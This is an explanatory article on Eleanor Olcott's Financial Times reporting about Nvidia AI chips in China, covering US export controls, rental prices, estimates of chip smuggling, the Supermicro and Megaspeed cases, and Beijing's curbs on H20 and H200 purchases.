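# Eleanor Olcott's Financial Times reporting on Nvidia chips, US export controls and smuggling to China

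## The US controls and the first signs that they leaked, 2022 to 2024

Eleanor Olcott is the China technology correspondent of the Financial Times and works from Beijing, according to the World Economic Forum's *Eleanor Olcott* page. Since at least 2023 she has written, often with colleagues, about the effects in China of US export controls on advanced chips. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries, or require the seller to get a government licence first. Most of the chips in her reporting come from the American company Nvidia, and she often writes about how Chinese companies find computing power when they are not allowed to buy the best chips.

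These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many calculations at once. AI developers need them for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. The computing power used in training has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), and no single chip can supply nearly enough for a large model. Developers therefore split the work among thousands of GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle waiting for data, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. The speed of these links, called interconnect bandwidth, therefore matters as well as the speed of each chip, and it was central to the first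 US rule.

### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the controls, announced broad chip restrictions on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified them by arguing that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its citizens. From 21 October, exporters needed a licence to ship the most capable AI chips to China. The rule also limited China's ability to make such chips at home.

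A chip needed a licence only if it was very fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia had expected about $400 million of Chinese sales in a single quarter and did not want to lose them. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) recounts how the company slowed the links on its two leading chips, the A100 and the newer H100, to below the threshold and offered the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

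BIS closed that route a year later with its rule of 17 October 2023, summarised in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (BIS, 2023). The rule dropped link speed as a criterion and required a licence for any chip that passed either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, meaning computing power relative to the size of the chip. These thresholds covered the A800 and H800. The rule also required a licence for sales abroad to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so that Chinese groups could not buy through foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was weaker still. In September 2024, Meyer (2024), in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*, described it as the most powerful chip the company could still sell there. Washington restricted the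 H20 too in April 2025.

### Renting what Chinese firms could not buy

Both rules covered chips that cross a border. A customer who rents computing power over the internet receives no chip, and BIS treats the rental as a service outside its export regulations, according to *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A Chinese company that could not import an A100 could therefore rent time on one in another country without a licence.

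Olcott was reporting on the subject by March 2023, five months after the first rule. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) credits her, Demetri Sevastopulo and Qianer Liu with a Financial Times article published that month, and Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* quotes a passage from it. Two staff members told the reporters that iFlytek, a state-backed voice recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, was renting A100s. Three senior employees said that SenseTime, a facial recognition group under the same sanctions, had bought banned components through intermediaries. AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company founded by former employees of Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud business, charged $10 an hour for eight A100s.

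"Evade" is a strong word for part of this. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that renting cloud services required no licence. CSET, writing about what appears to be the same article, saw no evidence in it that the cloud provider was outside China. A data centre inside China could still lawfully use A100s that it had bought before October 2022. SenseTime's purchases are harder to excuse, because the company was seeking goods that the rules denied it. Renting abroad also became an open business. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia servers in data centres outside China.

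### The September 2024 rental prices

On 6 September 2024 the Financial Times published "Nvidia's AI Chips are Cheaper to Rent in China Than US", by Ryan McMorrow and Olcott. They found four small Chinese cloud providers that charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while US providers charged about $10 for a similar server. That is about $0.75 per chip per hour in China and $1.25 in the US, so the Chinese price was about 40% lower. The article's date and byline come from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

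TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024) and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* both relay more of the report in detail. Sellers advertised A100s and H100s openly on the shopping site Taobao and the social media platform Xiaohongshu. Traders in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia shipped chips or whole servers to Hong Kong, and from there the goods went on to Shenzhen. Some Chinese firms set up new companies abroad to do the buying, and some smugglers etched the serial numbers off the chips. Nvidia replied that it sold mainly to well-known partners and complied with US rules. It said it could not track its products once customers resold them, but would act if it found a customer breaking the controls.

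| | In China | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s for an hour, small providers | about $6 | about $10 (US providers) |
| Eight A100s for an hour, large providers | two to four times as much, so roughly $12 to $24 | $15 to $32 (Amazon Web Services) |
| One H100 to buy | $23,000 to $30,000 (Shenzhen electronics market) | $20,000 to $23,000 (Nvidia's official price) |

### Do low rents point to smuggling?

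Industry sources told the Financial Times that the low rents hinted at a healthy supply of Nvidia chips in China. Tom's Hardware went further and described the rents as a sign of widespread smuggling, while GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* says it is unclear how the chips were getting in. The rents suggest fairly directly that the chips were plentiful, at least by the single server, but they don't show that the chips were smuggled. Other things equal, a ban that worked well would have made A100s scarce in China and pushed the rent above the American level, but the rent was below it.

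Nvidia sold A100s in China until the autumn of 2022, and Gupta and colleagues describe Chinese companies stockpiling GPUs once they saw restrictions coming. A provider that bought its servers then has already spent the money, so it will rent them out for anything above running costs. But old stock does not grow, so it cannot fully explain why prices fell. AI-Galaxy was asking $10 in March 2023, and eighteen months later four small providers were asking 40% less. The comparison is rough because it sets one provider against four, but a fall of that size suggests either new chips or less demand for the old ones.

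The US never approved H100s for sale in China, so, unlike with A100s, there was no lawful stock from before the ban to draw on. After the US tightened its controls in October 2023, a server with eight H100s cost as much as 3.2mn yuan in China. By September 2024 the price had fallen 22% to about 2.5mn yuan. That fall in price under stricter rules is better evidence of smuggling than the A100 rents that made the headline.

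Cheap smuggled chips also don't explain the low rents. An H100 in Shenzhen cost 15% to 30% more than Nvidia's official price, and A100s often sold at a slight markup too. A provider that pays more for its hardware than an American one, yet charges less to rent it out, must have some other reason for its low prices.

Cheaper electricity alone cannot explain the $4 gap in hourly rent. Eight A100s draw a little over 3 kilowatts, and even if cooling and the rest of the server double that, the power costs about 65 cents an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Subsidies are a more plausible explanation. EMARKETER, drawing on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, mentions operators who used their data centres to get subsidised electricity or state-backed loans and never meant to run AI in them. An earlier Financial Times article, which TechPowerUp summarises, described vouchers worth $140,000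 to $280,000 to help start-ups pay for computing, but vouchers give customers more to spend and so would tend to raise the listed rent.

Weak demand is a better explanation. In March 2025 TechSpot reported that renting a server with eight H100s cost 75,000 yuan a month, down from a high of about 180,000, and blamed an oversupply of computing power. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) cites Chinese news reports that up to 80% of new capacity was unused, and Sixth Tone also describes a short building boom that left investors with idle data centres. This evidence dates from half a year after McMorrow and Olcott's report, so it can only suggest what conditions were like in September 2024. Weak demand also doesn't explain how the H100s in those servers reached China, since Nvidia had no permission to sell them there.

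Comparing large and small Chinese providers avoids differences between national markets, but the price gap between them could exist without smuggled chips. One source told the Financial Times that big companies had to think about compliance and were reluctant to use smuggled chips, while small ones worried less. Yet Amazon's price in the table is also one and a half to three times the $10 that other US providers charged. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, stress stability and security, which customers pay extra for in any country.

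Rents do not show how many chips were smuggled. In the September report, a Chinese start-up founder guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. CNAS cited that guess in 2025 alongside investigations by several news outlets. Its own statistical model, which extrapolates from known cases, gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips for 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, testified to the science committee of the US House of Representatives that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources had told him big H100 operations were running by early 2024. That timing agrees with the falling server price. Epoch AI has since added up allegations of diverted or missing chips equal in computing power to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Most of these allegations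 have not yet been proven in court.

### Cheaper models and offices in California

Chinese developers were still worried about chips, even if H100s were arriving in such numbers. On 19 October 2024 Olcott (2024) reported on how they were making do with less and struggling to secure a steady and ample supply of high-end chips. Six weeks earlier, she and McMorrow had found servers on offer at low prices. These reports can both be true, because the low-priced offers came from small providers, and a start-up that wants eight GPUs for an afternoon is in a different market from one that wants several thousand, linked together and available for months.

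Her main example was 01.ai, a Beijing start-up under Lee Kai-Fu, the former head of Google China. Lee said that its model Yi-Lightning had cost $3mn to pre-train. Pre-training is the long first stage, before developers adapt a model to particular uses. At September's Chinese rent of $0.75 an hour, $3mn would pay for 4 million A100-hours, or 2,000 chips for about twelve weeks, though 01.ai may have trained the model differently. The $3mn figure is Lee's own and covers only pre-training. A ranking based on users' scores put 01.ai joint third among companies, level with Elon Musk's x.AI and behind OpenAI and Google.

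Lee credited a smaller set of training data and better use of the hardware. Many Chinese groups, including 01.ai and DeepSeek, had also adopted a design usually called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model on any given piece of text, so each answer takes less computing. Olcott added that the design is more likely to fail in training because engineers have to coordinate the "experts".

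The larger companies were in a price war, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had cut their inference prices by more than 90%. 01.ai charged 14 cents per million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), against $4.40 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That 31-fold gap overstates 01.ai's price advantage, since GPT-4o was a much larger model; OpenAI's smaller o1-mini cost 26 cents in Olcott's comparison. The price cuts also do not establish that the larger companies had learned to run their models on a tenth of the computing power, because sellers in a price war may accept losses to win customers.

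A month later, on 19 November, Olcott reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and the food delivery company Meituan were expanding AI teams in California and approaching staff at American rivals. Alibaba was recruiting in Sunnyvale for an AI search engine for merchants. ByteDance researchers in the state were working on its large language model, Doubao, with colleagues in China and Singapore, under a manager based mainly in Beijing. One former OpenAI researcher described being bombarded with messages from Chinese companies.

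The article, which was about hiring, also reported that no rule stopped a US-based company with a Chinese owner from using high-end chips in American data centres. The 2023 requirement for a licence to supply Chinese subsidiaries anywhere in the world did not prevent this, because it applies to exports, and a chip in a Virginia data centre has not left the country, whoever is using it. Olcott did not report that any of the Californian teams had trained a model this way. In January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed making cloud providers verify the identity of users who train AI models and report what those users do. More than two years later, Carnegie Endowment (2026) still described sales to US subsidiaries of foreign companies as outside the bureau's authority. By then, Congress was debating a bill, known as RASA, that would count remote access to computing power as an export.

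## H20 stockpiling and the billion-dollar smuggling report, 2025

While traders in Shenzhen sold banned H100s, China's largest internet companies were lawfully buying the weaker H20 in much larger numbers. *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025) cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 and earned around $12bn from them. Demand jumped in early 2025 after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that outperformed many leading American ones and was reportedly built with cheaper, less capable chips. Investors worried that technology companies would need fewer expensive chips, and Nvidia lost about $600bn in market value.

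In China, however, demand for Nvidia's H20 chips rose. Many companies wanted to offer DeepSeek's models to their own customers, which required computing power. Tencent began adding DeepSeek to WeChat in February, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance increased their H20 orders. Sources told Reuters that month that DeepSeek was the main reason, rather than fear of new US rules.

Nikkei Asia's sources described a different motive. According to its report, which KrASIA republished, the three companies had been preparing since 2024 for Washington to cut off the H20. They asked Nvidia for around a million chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued the orders at more than $12bn. Both motives probably mattered, but a surge in users doesn't explain why the companies wanted a year's supply within a few months. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company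 said every major company in the sector had been stockpiling the chip, which was still legal.

### The April ban and the July reversal

The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, when Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth of the chips but had not yet filled all the orders. Lim (2025), in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*, reported that the company would take a $5.5bn charge, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading. The charge was for H20 stock that Nvidia could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had also given up $15bn in potential sales.

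The administration changed course in July, presenting the decision as part of negotiations with China over rare earth magnets, whose export Beijing had limited. Legislators from both US parties condemned it. Nvidia argued that Chinese developers would otherwise switch to chips from its rival Huawei and the software that goes with them. According to a Reuters report in Business Day, *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production*, Nvidia ordered 300,000 new H20s in late July, on top of 600,000 to 700,000 in stock. The Commerce Department had still not approved any licences, and Beijing soon began warning Chinese companies off the chip.

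### What Wu and Olcott reported

For about three months, Chinese companies could not lawfully import even the H20. On 24 July 2025, Zijing Wu and Olcott reported in the Financial Times that at least $1bn worth of stronger Nvidia chips had entered China in that time. Their investigation, which Singh summarised for Reuters in *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*, drew on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. Distributors from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces had sold H100s, H200s and B200s, none of which Nvidia could then sell in China.

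The B200, the most important of these, belongs to Blackwell, a newer generation than the H100. In May, several distributors began selling it to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI groups. Wu and Olcott called it the most sought-after chip on the black market and said it was widely available. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400m of the $1bn. Industry experts told the reporters that Chinese groups obtained restricted chips through Southeast Asian countries, and the Commerce Department was discussing new controls on exports to places such as Thailand.

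Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it services only authorised products. That doesn't show how much smuggling took place, and buyers could also get service elsewhere. Within days, Reuters reported that repairs of banned Nvidia GPUs, many of them smuggled, were booming in China.

Reuters said that it could not independently verify the investigation, but it did not report finding a mistake in it. China does not forbid the sale of chips that the US controls, so a distributor there has little reason to avoid putting a deal in writing, which makes the contracts more credible. But a contract shows only that two companies agreed on a sale, and the servers may not have arrived. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* describes the total as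 an estimate based on contracts that the Financial Times had reviewed. The investigation is therefore strong evidence of a large trade in B200s and weaker evidence for the exact sum.

### Did the H20 ban cause the smuggling?

The timing suggests that the ban drove buyers to the black market, but they had a reason to go there even without it, because smuggled chips cost less for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the $1bn into about 24,000 chips. It assumes that 55% were B200s, each with the computing capacity of about two and a half H100s, which brings the total to 44,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same combined capacity), at about $23,000 each. China had imported almost $18bn worth of H20s before the ban, which Epoch AI counts as 220,000 H100-equivalents, at about $82,000 each.

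By this measure, buyers got three to four times as much computing power per dollar on the black market as they did from Nvidia. The measure understates the H20's usefulness because it counts only arithmetic operations per second, while answering requests also depends on fast memory, which the H20 has. Smuggled servers also come without Nvidia's support. Still, a company that wanted to train a large model had good reason to prefer smuggled B200s, even while H20s were legal.

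The H20 ban probably added to demand for smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks buyers lost some interest in the grey market when Washington lifted the ban. But smuggling was already large in 2024, when anyone in China could order an H20.

### From $1bn to a total for the whole country

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power for AI. The chips that Wu and Olcott reported on come to 44,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that total, but their report covers three months and Epoch AI's estimate covers essentially two years. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI estimates 480,000, or an average of 120,000 a quarter. The chips in the newspaper's report equal more than a third of that quarterly average.

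The estimate combines two calculations, one starting from diversion outside China (the removal of chips from a lawful supply chain) and the other from resale inside the country. Every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

| Method | Starting point | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Indictments and press investigations | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
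| Resale | Number of sellers and their yearly volumes | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | Weighted average of both | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion calculation starts with the publicly alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected cases. In a rough version of the calculation, doubts about the two largest cases lower the count to about 190,000, and a general allowance for false reports lowers it to about 150,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all diversion, the true total is four times that, or about 600,000. At a detection rate of 10% it would be about 1.5 million, and at 80% about 190,000.

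So the estimate depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI bases its central value of about 25% partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling might be easier to detect than either, since servers are large and have serial numbers, or harder, since the buyers are in a country whose government has no interest in catching them.

Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes there were between 20 and 200 sellers in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. For the months of the H20 ban, it raised the upper limit to 40,000 chips a year to allow for sellers as big as Gate of the Era. Because the estimate uses Wu and Olcott's findings, it can't independently confirm them.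 Epoch AI also took much of the resale method from the earlier CNAS study, so the broad agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence than it seems.

Estimates may also count the same chips twice. A server that prosecutors describe leaving a warehouse in Taiwan or Malaysia may be one that the Financial Times found on sale in China. Epoch AI avoids this by averaging its two calculations instead of adding them. Adding the newspaper's 44,000 to the 282,000 in the diversion database would reintroduce the risk.

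### The Supermicro indictment

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. The larger involves servers that Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer, builds with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two others, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the three used false documents and a pass-through company, and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors.

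Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, puts the alleged scheme at $2.5bn and reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. The $2.5bn is the value of the servers that went to the pass-through company. Prosecutors explicitly trace only about $510m worth to China, in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants ended up there. Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from half to all of the $2.5bn worth reached China.

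The indictment supports Wu and Olcott on an important point, because it describes B200s going to China in the same spring that they found distributors selling them. Their article also repeatedly named Supermicro as a maker of popular black-market servers, notably those of Gate of the Era. The goods in the two accounts could overlap heavily. Smuggled hardware can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so servers worth $510m at that price might fetch between $765m and just over $1bn. But prosecutors and reporters may also have been describing two separate streams, and nobody has published the serial numbers needed to tell.

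Servers that reached China in April were probably ordered before Washington restricted the H20 in the middle of that month.

Cases with firmer proof are much smaller. A plea deal involving a company named Hao Global covers 1,776 chips that investigators believe reached China. In a Florida case, prosecutors told the court that a sham property company had helped get 400 A100s into China. Three people now facing smuggling allegations tried to order 750 servers for $170m in 2023, but a supplier's compliance checks stopped the purchase.

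New cases also keep appearing. On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers worth more than $300m through third countries (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). Epoch AI had published its estimate five months earlier, so the estimate could not have included his case. If most smuggling goes undetected for a long time, one would expect new cases of this size.

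### Megaspeed

The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but could also be in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI therefore puts the number diverted at anywhere from zero to 50,000.

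The US Commerce Department had already opened an investigation in 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, US agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang (not to be confused with Nvidia's Jensen Huang). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no report of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

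Singapore is running its own, narrower investigation. It does not enforce American export controls, so the possible crime there is lying about where servers are going. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that companies under investigation bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company. The ministry also complained that Supermicro had given it only limited cooperation.

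Singapore has prosecuted other people for server fraud. The first three defendants appeared in court in February 2025 in a case involving Dell and Supermicro machines, The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025) reported. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person and two more companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026).

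Megaspeed became front-page news that month, when Jensen Huang resigned after revelations of a relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any goods under US export controls and should expect a refusal. The bureau cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

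The largest figure in the affair comes from a Financial Times investigation in November 2026. According to *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026), the investigation described a network of shell companies around Alice Huang, and US officials accuse the network of diverting about 240,000 chips to China. That is nearly five times the gap at Megaspeed and well above the 136,000 GPUs that Bloomberg said Megaspeed had imported, so most of the chips would have to come from other buyers or later shipments. If the officials are right, this network alone moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025, though that estimate may be too low. Faisal knew of no charges against Alice Huang.

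Evidence of actual machines in China covers far fewer chips but is much harder to dispute. On 2 December 2026 The Straits Times published *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, a New York Times investigation based on hundreds of pages of filings with China's central bank. Companies had pledged servers as loan collateral and listed the serial numbers. The reporters matched these with records on the websites of Supermicro and another manufacturer, Gigabyte, and identified nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at three companies with ties to Alice Huang and her family. Most held H100s or H200s, and 28 held Blackwell chips. At the usual eight chips per server, the nearly 400 servers would hold about 3,200 chips, or little more than 1% of the 240,000. Washington has allowed H200 sales to China since December 2025, but many of the filings are older. Supermicro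 said it did not do business with the companies.

Two days before that article appeared, Nvidia said it would require overseas buyers to run software that tracks where its chips are. In 2024 it had told the Financial Times that it could not track its products after resale. Jensen Huang told US lawmakers on 1 December that Nvidia had complied with the controls and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. According to Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips still reaching China?* (2026), he acknowledged in Senate testimony that week that smugglers were still getting the company's chips into China.

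## Beijing turns buyers away from Nvidia, August 2025 to late 2026

While smugglers were bringing barred chips into China, the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chips Nvidia could legally sell them. In September 2024, as Meyer recounts, Bloomberg reported that regulators had issued guidance steering AI companies away from the H20. Nvidia's shares fell and those of Chinese chipmakers jumped, but the rush for H20s followed only a few months later. The government pressed much harder after Washington lifted its own H20 ban in July 2025.

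### The H20 security dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia's representatives over "serious security issues" with the H20. Officials were concerned about possible backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider spy on a chip's user, locate the chip or shut it down. The next day the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary headlined "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" It described a scenario in which electric cars lost power on the highway, and called on Nvidia to prove that its chips were safe (Lim, 2025, *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*). Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor, but a chipmaker cannot easily prove that a hidden feature does not exist.

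The summons seems to have put buyers off anyway. China Daily's *Demand for Nvidia's H20 chip lacklustre in China* (2025) quoted a manager at a large distributor as saying that big companies, on which H20 sales depend, had become reluctant to buy. China Daily is state-owned and its source was anonymous. Analysts told Lim that demand was still strong, but both accounts may be true, since a company may want a chip and still not order it while the regulator is watching. One of the analysts, Ray Wang of the Futurum Group, said the big internet companies preferred Nvidia for its memory, software and networking. These companies also compete with Huawei in cloud computing and AI models, and would rather not depend on it for chips.

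In August, Chinese officials pressed companies to justify their H20 purchases. Qianer Liu, who shared a byline with Olcott on the March 2023 cloud article, then reported for The Information that Nvidia had told some suppliers to suspend work on the chip. Liu's article, *Nvidia Orders Halt to H20 Production After China Directive Against Purchases*, linked the suspension to an instruction from Beijing. Nvidia had by then agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China, the Financial Times reported. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese telecoms industry association, told China Daily that the deal would deepen companies' distrust of Nvidia and speed up the adoption of Chinese chips.

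### The RTX Pro 6000D order

On 17 September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had gone further that week, telling companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers. Zijing Wu, Cheng Leng and Tim Bradshaw wrote the article, and Olcott appears to have contributed reporting.

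The newspaper's first version described an order to stop buying all of Nvidia's AI chips. It later removed the word "all", and Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) corrected its summary to match. Bloomberg's own sources also described an order about one product, the RTX Pro 6000D. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) describes it as a workstation chip that companies can use for AI and that Nvidia designed to stay within the US limits. Some coverage kept the broader claim, including Semafor's *China bans Nvidia's AI chips* (2025), which reported that China had barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips altogether.

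Investors treated the order as good news for Chinese technology. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 2.5% in early trading, while an index of the main technology companies listed in Hong Kong rose 4.2%. Days earlier, Beijing had found that Nvidia had violated Chinese antitrust law.

### The H200: approval in Washington, refusal at the border

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Wang and Delach, two student analysts at CSET, explain in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that the administration argued the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. The formal approval in January 2026 also required an independent laboratory to verify what the chips could do, and limited Nvidia to selling China at most half as many as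 it sold to American customers.

By then Beijing was already resisting H200 purchases. On 7 January RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* relayed a report by The Information that officials had asked some companies to pause H200 orders and would probably require them to buy Chinese chips. Nine days later the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs had blocked H200 shipments and that makers of parts for the chip had paused production. Nvidia had expected more than a million orders from China. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* (2026) noted that the Financial Times report relied on two people and that Reuters could not immediately verify it. It is unclear whether Olcott worked on the Financial Times report or on the newspaper's later H200 reports in March and August.

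Beijing still allowed some purchases. Early in 2026 it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s, Wang and Delach write, but the companies had not placed orders. Officials were also considering whether to make every H200 buyer take a quota of Chinese chips. In Washington, the State Department was pushing for tighter conditions, and a national security review was holding up the licences.

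In late February Nvidia said it had US licences to ship "small amounts". On 5 March the Financial Times reported that the company had stopped making H200s for China. Nvidia had moved the manufacturing capacity at its supplier TSMC to its next generation of hardware, Vera Rubin, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output*. Beijing was only partly responsible for that decision. Washington was delaying sales too, and Nvidia had plenty of other customers. Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026) reported in May that worldwide demand for its data-centre chips had reached a record.

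By May, Washington had licensed sales to about ten Chinese companies, leaving Chinese permission as the main remaining obstacle. Nvidia still did not know whether any H200s would reach those companies, even after Jensen Huang accompanied Trump on a state visit to China.

### Small shipments and a stockpile in Hong Kong

In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Companies had to say how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The chips were for training, and Beijing wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought this was a temporary measure to ease a shortage of training capacity and that self-sufficiency was still the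 goal. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip.

The Financial Times reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s that summer. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, had to approve every purchase. US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Chinese regulators wanted most of them kept outside the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China at the end of August.

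By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. In August the Financial Times had put Nvidia's stock of H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers, at around 500,000. The two figures probably include many of the same chips. Several large internet companies had by then received about 10,000 each. If five had, their total of 50,000 would be less than a tenth of the number in Hong Kong.

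Prices on the mainland's unofficial market rose. One person told Reuters that sellers were asking more than 6mn yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. In 2024, falling prices for H100 servers suggested that supply was growing. The more recent increase suggests scarcity, although growing demand for AI would also raise prices. Small numbers of H200s also entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes. Since Washington now lets approved Chinese customers buy the chip, some of that trade may be evading Beijing's restrictions rather than Washington's.

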